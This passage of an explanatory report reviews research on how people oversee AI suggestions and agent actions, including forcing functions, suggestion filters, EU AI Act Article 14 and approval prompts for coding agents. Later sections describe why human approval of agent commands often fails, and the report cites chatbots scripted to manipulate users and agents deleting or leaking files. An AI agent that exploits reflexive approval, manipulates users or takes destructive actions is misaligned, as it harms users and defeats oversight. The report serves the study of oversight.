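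In the main comparison, 129 students were randomly assigned to two groups. Both groups had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing a reason.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and written reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

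By the formula for discrimination, the two groups score:

- Decision only: $z(0.81) - z(0.65) = 0.88 - 0.39 = 0.49$
- Decision and written reason: $z(0.86) - z(0.41) = 1.08 + 0.23 = 1.31$

The increase in $d'$ from about 0.5 to 1.3 is large compared with the effects of the other interface changes described so far. General wariness can't explain it, because students who wrote reasons accepted at least as many sound suggestions as the other students did. Acceptance of all four kinds of flawed suggestion fell significantly.

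Asking for separate decisions seems to have had very little effect by itself. A third group of 62 students first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, as in a commercial assistant. Of these, 32% accepted everything, almost the same share as among students who had to decide eight times. Students can click "accept" eight times without thinking any more than they would to click it once.

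This third group provides only a rough baseline. Because of a configuration error, students who chose to accept some suggestions could not select more than one. The group's first choice is still valid, so we know how many students accepted everything, but we can't calculate how many sound or flawed suggestions the group would have accepted. That leaves open whether deciding item by item helps people who don't want to accept the whole list.

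### Shallow reasons that still helped

The reasons were often poor. Some students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice", without considering whether this evidence was relevant or real. Many who accepted the unsuitable structure just repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion, such as better flow.

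Students also rejected flawed suggestions for reasons that had little to do with the flaw. Of the 24 who objected that the invented theory contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, 18 gave no other reason. They would have rejected a real theory on the same grounds. Only 14 students questioned whether the claim was true. Some of them looked up the theory or the journal, and others doubted the claim because it conflicted with what they knew. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion, which may have been their considered view or a quick way to get past the text box.

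Writing reasons helped a lot even though many of the reasons were shallow. Having to write something probably made students read each suggestion more slowly, and a weak reason may have been enough to make some of them hesitate. The request may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues think a hint alone is unlikely to explain the result, since it should have made students doubt the sound suggestions too. But they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of spending more time without another group that wrote something equally long that didn't involve evaluating the suggestion.

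Students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, which may have been important because neither choice was easier. A product that requires a reason for dismissing a suggestion but lets people accept with one click would probably make them miss more errors, as the compulsory corrections did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time to decide on all eight suggestions was about two minutes without reasons and five minutes with them, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. If 10% of suggestions were flawed and written reasons raised the catch rate from 35% to 59%, as they did here, people would spend about 37 more minutes per 100 suggestions and catch 2.4 more errors. That is about 15 minutes per extra error, or three minutes if half of the suggestions were flawed,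 as in the experiment. Requiring written reasons therefore makes sense for changes to a drug protocol but not for every change in punctuation.

The true benefit could be even smaller if people pay less attention when errors are rare. The activity was also ungraded, which may have discouraged effort, and the researchers didn't check whether the students' final proposals were any better. Students who already knew the relevant theories had an advantage in spotting the invented one. Because a text box can only prompt people to use what they already know, the requirement may help well-prepared students most.

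Tao and colleagues mention Australian university instructors who already require students to keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words justifying each decision to use or reject AI output. Entries of that length would take far longer to write than the brief reasons in the experiment, and nobody has shown that writing longer reasons helps people catch more errors.

### Questions about an AI system's plan

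People can write anything in a text box, so a more specific question might help them think better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and an AI system that showed a plan and then a draft based on it. The five writing tasks included analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a city council meeting. They planted a different error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing necessary step, and irrelevant steps. The errors carried over into the drafts.

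After an initial look at the plan and draft, participants did one of four things:

- **No question:** they clicked "Proceed".
- **Assumptions:** they chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI system must have assumed, picking from a list or writing their own answer.
- **What if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the question about assumptions and then the "what if" question.

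Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

People asked to consider assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, and people asked to consider "what if" had the highest. No other difference between groups was significant. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, saying it reduced overreliance without making the task feel more demanding. But overreliance was not significantly lower with that question than with a plain "Proceed" button.

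A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that people who considered assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people with no question had. It also reversed the raw results' ranking of all four groups and their comparison between flawed and sound plans. Accidentally counting inaccurate feedback as accurate would produce this pattern. If that happened, the assumptions question beat having no question by a good margin, but otherwise it made people's feedback less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction, so their experiment doesn't give designers a good reason to choose the assumptions question.

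Uneven dropout adds a little more doubt. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished with no question and only 45 finished with the assumptions question. If less patient people gave up, those who remained would look more careful. (The group that answered both questions kept 59 people, though, so the assumptions question itself may not have driven anyone away.)

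People who answered both questions rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one did, but their overreliance was not significantly lower. This is another reason not to choose a forcing function by asking users which one they find useful.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions seemed to change where people looked. Some had skipped the plan and gone straight to the draft. After the questions, they read the plan and often the original material too. One participant, unsure how to begin checking a draft, realised after the assumptions question that the AI system had relied on information it didn't have. A useful question may work mainly by pointing people to evidence they would otherwise overlook.

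### When a required response doesn't help

In a prediction recorded before their experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrongly expected a compulsory written reply to be the best protection against manipulative chatbots. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot was instructed to steer them at ten points in the 28-message exchange, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel over another. In two of the five groups, a separate program, shown as an animated dog, barked when it detected manipulation and asked the person to reconsider.

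| | How often people followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message as practice | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss did significantly better than no protection. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the warning they could dismiss. Each group had only 30 people, so the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, and we can't conclude that requiring a reply did harm. But it didn't produce the expected benefit.

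The number of interruptions may explain why. We calculate from the detector's error rates that it raised about 13 alerts per person, roughly four of them false alarms on messages that the researchers hadn't scripted to be manipulative. People in the compulsory group therefore had to write a reply after almost every second message, though there was no minimum length and any text would do. Dismissing a false alarm takes one click, but a compulsory reply makes each one a chore.

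The reply was also less closely tied to the decision than in the classroom experiment, where students wrote a reason for accepting or rejecting a particular suggestion. The chatbot's users responded to a warning about the conversation and then made their choice separately, so they could write something sensible about flattery and still accept the recommendation that came with it.

Forcing functions have done no better in psychiatry. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), a paper on AI support for treating depression, noted that nobody had explored how psychiatric decisions would change if clinicians got AI advice after a delay or made an initial decision without it. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) have since tested three forcing functions with 373 participants, on decisions about whether psychiatric patients pose a risk of violence. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong and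 colleagues, none of the three reduced the bias from the AI system's recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only when the mistake is visible. A person who looks carefully at a photograph of a meal can see an ingredient that the AI system missed. But a biased prediction of violence may contain no visible mistake, and if the person shares the bias, more reflection could make them more comfortable with it. In such cases, showing the person evidence they lack or correcting the system may be more useful.

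### Habituation and lasting effects

People can learn to complete a forcing function without thinking, just as they learn to press Tab. In the classroom experiment, the repeated answer "Not really necessary" suggests that some students found a shortcut within eight suggestions. Someone who sees the same text box 50 times a day has far more chances to find one.

Research on computer security warnings offers some guidance, because their designers have faced this problem for much longer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, and that varying a warning's appearance slows this effect. People are also much more likely to disregard a message that interrupts them in the middle of a task than one that arrives at a quieter moment. For the shop's assistant, that suggests asking about the shipping rule when the programmer finishes a function,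 not while they are typing it.

In the same literature, designs that drew attention to the important information and temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed choice. So a compulsory step can work, perhaps because people in that research encountered it only when something was at stake. Reserving forcing functions for risky suggestions would keep them rare, which matters because approval prompts for AI agents also become less effective when they are frequent.

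We don't know whether the gains from forcing functions last. The meal experiment took an average of 15 minutes, the classroom experiment used part of one class, and the experiments on writing plans and chatbots each took an hour or less. None measured participants' later work. A forcing function that works on the first ten suggestions might not prevent the kind of drift that Zhang, Tong and colleagues found over a long sitting.

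The effect could also grow if, as Tao and colleagues hope, repeated practice in justifying decisions makes evaluation a habit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research that gives this some support. In it, people remembered what they had learned from AI recommendations only if they had actively considered the recommendations instead of just accepting them.

The shop could tell these possibilities apart by asking the question about its shipping rule for several weeks, then removing it for some programmers, and planting errors throughout. If the catch rate fell while the question was still there, people had probably stopped thinking about it. If the rate stayed high and dropped only when the question was removed, the question was still prompting them to check, and the shop would have to keep it. If the rate stayed high after the removal, the programmers had learned to check for themselves.

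## Withholding suggestions and targeting extra checks

If people had to write a reason for every suggestion, they would spend most of their effort on suggestions that are fine. Suppose a team handles 500 suggestions a day, 50 of them flawed. At the rates in the classroom experiment, asking for a reason every time would take about three hours and catch 12 more errors than not asking. If the 50 riskiest suggestions contained half of the errors, asking only about those would take about 18 minutes and catch six of those 12.

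Adding friction everywhere can also make people warier without improving their judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law school reasoning questions and estimated numbers from images. Researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the right advice. In some groups, people became more confident after misjudging whether to rely on the advice.

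### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, $c$ the chance that a person catches the error anyway, $\Delta c$ how much an extra check adds to that chance, $H$ the harm avoided by catching the error, and $k$ the cost of the check. The expected loss is $p(1-c)H$ without the check and $p(1-c-\Delta c)H + k$ with it. The check is therefore worthwhile when

$p \times \Delta c \times H > k$

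This example applies the rule to a routine text edit and a drug dose, using invented but plausible numbers. The check on the edit is a written reason, and the check on the dose is a two-minute recalculation from the patient's weight.

| | Text edit | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 10% | 1% |
| Added chance of catching it | 24 points | 50 points |
| Harm avoided | $1 | $10,000 |
| Expected benefit of the check | 2.4 cents | $50 |
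| Cost of the check | 37 cents | $4 |

The check is worthwhile for the dose, even though the dose is a tenth as likely to be wrong as the edit. A check becomes worthwhile when the error rate exceeds its cost divided by $\Delta c \times H$. That threshold is one error in 1,250 for the dose and over 100% for the edit, so asking for a reason for the edit would waste time even if every edit were wrong.

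A check can also make people reject correct suggestions, which adds to its cost. If recalculating led clinicians to reject 2% more of the correct doses, and each rejection cost $20 in delay, the check would cost about 40 cents more. That increase hardly matters in the dose example, but it could matter a lot where errors cost little and good suggestions are valuable.

A team can estimate the chance of error from its records of how often the system fails at each kind of task, as well as from a confidence score. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends that students verify every reference that a model generates, but only a 25% sample of the data that a tool extracts from a paper it has retrieved. This is teaching advice, not an experimental result, but it also bases the amount of checking on how likely each kind of task is to produce errors.

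### Hiding, asking first or getting a second look

A system that predicts an error in its suggestion can hide the suggestion, ask for the person's own answer before showing it, or show it and require a second look. Hiding protects people from wrong suggestions, but it also withholds correct ones when the prediction is mistaken. Hiding may suit tedious work, where Xu and colleagues found that even a wrong suggestion seemed to act as a shortcut and undermine careful reasoning.

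The choice should also depend on whether the person or the AI system is more likely to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated how likely each was to be right in every case in *Who Should I Trust*. Their participants guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

Each participant first judged 20 profiles alone. The software worked out simple rules that would explain the answers, and the participant corrected the rules. To estimate the participant's chance of being right about a new profile, the software applied the corrected rules to similar profiles with known incomes and measured how often the rules were right.

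The 289 participants then judged 20 more profiles, in five groups. The AI system was right 70% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 72.1% |
| The AI system's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Its answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| Its answer, but only after giving their own if they were likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Its explanation, with its answer hidden if they were likelier to be right | 75.4% |

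Only people using the fourth design were significantly more accurate than people shown the AI system's confidence score. People in the last two groups agreed with wrong AI answers significantly less often than those who saw the confidence score, while their agreement with right answers didn't differ significantly. This suggests they judged the answers better and were not just more wary of the AI.

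As expected, when the person was more likely than the AI system to be right but the system was right too, people did worse with the answer hidden than with either of the other two designs. Asking first avoids this loss because people still see the suggestion.

The method needs 20 practice judgements from each person and a set of similar cases with known answers. That is feasible for income profiles but much harder for code, where no two tasks are quite alike.

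A second look can also come from another person. Berger and colleagues analyse a scheme in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If there are two possible answers and everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy is

$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$

where $p_H$ is how often people are right and $p_{AI}$ is how often the AI system is. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI system 80%, the scheme is right 82.6% of the time and needs the second person in only 38% of cases. But if people are right 60% of the time and the AI system 90%, the scheme scores 79.2%, and it would be better to accept every AI answer.

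### What silence does to the remaining advice

Withholding some suggestions can change how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. People answered, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer.

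One group got advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the system would give advice only when it was likely to help. For this group, the system showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice to switch to a good option they hadn't picked. The table shows how often they followed this advice.

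| | Always advised | Sometimes no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves most expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the two groups significantly differently, although the drop in the less expert group could be due to chance. Average acceptance across everyone was about 64% with or without abstention, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

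Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept confident people from disregarding more of it over time. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later, while those who sometimes got none went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Actual skill didn't predict who responded this way. *When not to help* (2025) models a similar problem, in which an assistant chooses when to advise someone who may ignore the advice. In the model, the advice is always right, so any benefit from withholding it must come from how the person responds.

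Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the system sometimes withheld advice (2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64), while the others reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point gap unexplained. The always-advised group also got two recommendations to pick a particular good option even if they had already chosen another, which may have been tiresome, although the researchers found no sign that disagreements caused the decline.

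All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people catch errors. Greater receptiveness could be harmful if the remaining advice contains errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 suggestions are wrong and people catch 40% of them, so six get through. The system then withholds its 20 least certain suggestions, including six of the wrong ones. If people become more trusting and catch only 20% of the four that remain, 3.2 get through. If they also get 15% of the 20 withheld cases wrong when handling them alone, that adds three errors, for a total of 6.2, slightly more than before.

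### Filters that predict acceptance

Coding assistants already withhold many suggestions. But their filters usually predict whether the programmer will accept the code rather than whether it is correct, which is rarely clear from usage data.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, set out the reasoning behind such filters. A suggestion is worth showing if it is likely to save time, which requires the chance of acceptance to be at least

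$P^* = \dfrac{\text{time to check the suggestion} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting} - \text{time to edit it after accepting}}$

Suppose a suggestion appears without delay, and a programmer takes 5 seconds to check a line, 30 seconds to write it and 10 seconds to edit it. The assistant should then hide any line with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. This calculation resembles the rule for extra checks, but it has no term for harm. It assumes that programmers edit accepted code until it works, so a faulty shipping rule that nobody notices counts as time saved.

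Mozannar and colleagues used records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers to show that a filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions. Programmers had rejected 95% of the ones it would have hidden. But acceptance depends heavily on what the programmer is doing at the time. When 21 programmers labelled their own activity, such as thinking about the code or reading documentation, adding those labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 61.9% to 83.6%. Programmers may reject good code because it arrives at a bad moment. Mozannar and colleagues also warn that choosing suggestions by their chance of acceptance can lower their quality.

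JetBrains, which makes programming tools, has tested filters on real users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that decides when to generate a suggestion and another that decides whether to show it. Both were trained on data about which suggestions users had accepted, ignored or dismissed. In randomised comparisons for three programming languages, the second model raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, though these drops could be due to chance.

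A filter can raise the acceptance rate while people accept fewer suggestions. For example, if programmers would accept 30 of 100 suggestions and the filter hides 36, including two of those 30, they accept 28 of 64, and the rate rises from 30% to 44%. De Moor and colleagues didn't measure whether the accepted code was correct. Their filter also hid code that wouldn't compile, which catches some errors, but a line such as `return total > 50` can compile and still be wrong.

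Some filters don't use the code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, used signals such as typing speed and recent acceptances to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. After they turned the filter on, it blocked 35% of requests for suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

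Hiding unwanted suggestions can't explain all of that rise. Programmers accepted code in 22% of all requests, including those the filter blocked, up from 18%, and hiding suggestions can't directly raise that share. Fewer interruptions may have made people more receptive, or their tasks may have changed. The researchers compared two periods without random assignment, and only nine people used the tool regularly.

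In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), the same team varied the delay before each suggestion. Acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with one that adapted to the programmer. The share of suggestions that programmers rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. Better timing can get people to read suggestions, which they must do to catch errors.

But both designs could reinforce careless habits. After a run of acceptances, the filter lets more suggestions through and the timer shortens the delay before they appear. Someone who presses Tab without reading would therefore get more suggestions, and sooner, than someone who carefully rejects flawed code. To target errors, a team would need to train the filter on evidence of correctness, such as test results and bugs that programmers later had to fix.

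### Errors that look safe

Even a filter trained on correctness will miss errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose a system estimates that a drug dose has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The rule skips the check because this is well below the threshold of one in 1,250. If one in 100 such doses is actually wrong, the hospital saves $4 by skipping a check worth $50. Confident errors are also the main reason routing cases between people and AI systems has gained so little, and they can get past automated checks on an AI agent's actions.

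A second source of information can expose some of these errors. In the income experiment, people caught more of the AI system's confident mistakes when they saw both estimates or answered first than when they saw only its confidence. But when the estimates wrongly favoured the AI system, accuracy was significantly lower in all three new designs. The tie-breaking scheme also misses some errors. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI system 80%, both are wrong in 6% of cases, and because they agree, nobody checks the answer again. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends giving people explanations or other evidence about the task, since these may expose errors that a confidence score doesn't.

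Teams usually know more about how much harm an error would do than about where the next one will occur, so it makes sense to check every high-dose prescription, for example, whatever its score. For lower-risk suggestions, the team can check a random sample of those the filter marks as safe. If it finds no errors in $n$ of them, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below $3/n$. Showing that an error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 checks without an error, while showing that doses are safe enough to skip the two-minute recalculation would take 3,750.

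### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these design questions a legal matter. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

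- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Providers can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to implement. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room to concentrate checks where errors do the most harm. For remote biometric identification, the article requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate.

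Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, set two start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, these include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control.
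- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts and toys.

Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary coding assistant at an online shop is unlikely to count as high-risk, but software that recommends drug doses may if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

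The article requires designers to help people stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) likewise describe the provider's duty as enabling awareness. A warning may not be enough, since the "Verify" label in Skitka's simulator had no effect on how many errors people made. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A planted-error trial would give a provider more direct evidence.

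## Asking people to approve an agent's plans and actions

An AI agent can do damage before anyone sees its finished work. If the online shop asks a coding agent to clear out old test data and it deletes real orders, reading its code afterwards won't restore them. Most agents therefore stop before some actions and show an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow or refuse the action.

Agents often ask people to approve a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to do something such as delete files or install software. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense script that checked that the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. It didn't explain in plain words that a single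 word would change. One option was to approve the script and never see a prompt for that kind of command again.

Agents get permission in four main ways, and most products combine several of them.

| Method | What the person sees | What happens out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The command or file change, with buttons to allow or refuse it | Actions that the product treats as harmless, such as reading a project file |
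| Standing rule | The rule, once, when they write it or click "don't ask again" | Every later action that matches the rule |
| Plan approval | A list of intended steps before the work starts | The commands that carry out each step, unless they need their own approval |
| Automated check | Usually nothing, unless the check blocks something and the agent asks what to do | Every action the check allows |

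*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) looked at 21 agent products in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit where it could act, and 14 let people write rules for it. Since then, automated checks have become more prominent. In August, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using one by default on most individual and team plans. A later version extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

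### The planted dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made the switch. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve actions by reflex.

The 97% can't show that by itself. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

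Anthropic's stronger evidence comes from 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

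| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People rarely caught the commands that the check missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. If people and the check had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

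Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation is a likely cause, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

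The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. None of their own code or customers were at risk, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful.

Each tester got only one planted command, so catching one couldn't put them on guard for the next. But this also means we can't tell whether a few testers were reliably careful or all of them were careful some of the time. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused or the check blocked, so we can't calculate $d'$ for the testers or the check.

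Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it had a commercial interest in the result because agents that don't stop to ask can work for longer. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the result more credible. But the automated check has rules against particular kinds of harm, such as mass deletion and sending data to outsiders, and it would have had an advantage if the planted commands came from the same list. The programmer Simon Willison recalls a conversation a month before publication in which Anthropic's Cat Wu said the check was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the design to explain. An independent repeat on people's own projects would be useful, mainly to find out how far the 13.6% holds outside this test.

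Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. It covers only real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

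### One dangerous prompt in a thousand

Suppose the shop's programmers answer 10,000 approval prompts over a few months, and ten of the commands are dangerous. At the testers' average rate, they would stop 1.4 of the ten, and the rest would run. If they gave every prompt the attention that testers gave early in a session, they would stop 1.7. With the attention testers gave late in a long session, they would stop 0.5.

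At five seconds per prompt, the programmers spend about 14 hours on approvals, or about ten hours for each dangerous command they stop. If they refuse 3% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they refuse 300 commands, almost 299 of which aren't dangerous. Some of those refusals will still be useful, such as when they stop an agent that has misunderstood the task.

The true number of catches could be even lower, because people may miss more dangerous commands when such commands are rarer. Each tester met one in a single session, while these programmers meet one in every thousand prompts. Students who sorted blood cells for Epping and colleagues missed more cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. Working on a real shop, however, should increase the number of catches.

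An automated check that caught 89% would stop about nine of the ten, but it would also block some safe commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. At that rate, about 40 safe commands would be blocked here. The agent usually responds to a block by trying another route, so most of the 40 would cause a short delay without needing a person's attention.

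### Why people reject plans

Nobody planted errors in those plans, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes, and it doesn't show that people review plans well and actions badly. People who rejected 39% of plans for reasons unrelated to mistakes would reject about 39% of the flawed ones by chance.

People can disagree with many things in a plan besides its errors. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to move the shipping rule into a new file, make orders over 50 dollars ship free, and update the tests. The programmer may reject the plan because they would rather keep the rule where it is, without ever noticing that an order of exactly 50 dollars will now be charged for shipping. If the agent returns with a plan that makes the same changes but keeps the rule in its current file, they will probably approve it.

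Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and gets the person a better plan, while refusing a command in the middle of a task may only delay work they want done.

Developers' accounts fit this reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but people also know what they asked for and can compare a plan with it without investigating technical details.

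Approving plans is therefore a good way to catch a misunderstanding before the agent has spent an hour on it, but it leaves the commands unchecked. "Remove old build files" is a reasonable step in a plan, but the command that carries it out may also delete the source code. To learn whether people catch errors in plans, a team would have to insert some deliberately, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

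Developers who check an agent's code closely don't always check its actions closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 105 people said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share among less careful code reviewers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

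The 61% figure may overstate the problem, because it counts developers who often approve any one of seven kinds of action without careful review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. It is also sensible to approve a familiar, harmless action without studying it. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded about two thirds of the submissions as incomplete, careless, duplicated or suspicious.

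Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. This suggests that training people about the dangers may not make them review actions more carefully.

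Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly what has changed) reported reviewing four kinds of action more closely, including destructive commands. That may only mean that careful people like diffs. It may also mean that a diff, unlike a bare command, shows people how to check something.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people handle approval prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

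Nearly half of practitioners said they read carefully, yet only 13.6% of the testers refused a dangerous command. These were different people in different settings, and some practitioners will have overstated how carefully they read. But even careful readers can miss the danger if a command is hard to interpret. Many respondents also check selectively, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is reasonable, but it fails when a harmful command looks routine.

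Both problems appear among the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports describe agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the action went through under automatic approval, often because the user had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, there was a prompt, but it didn't make the action's effect clear. (Six cases involved both failures.) One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a very ordinary command, but the script contained the harmful code.

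Public reports over-represent spectacular accidents and don't show how often an approval prompt prevented one. But they suggest that when human review fails, it is usually because nobody was reviewing.

### Fewer prompts

Many people already reduce the number of approval prompts they see by writing standing rules or switching prompts off. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Most had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as one permitting every Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

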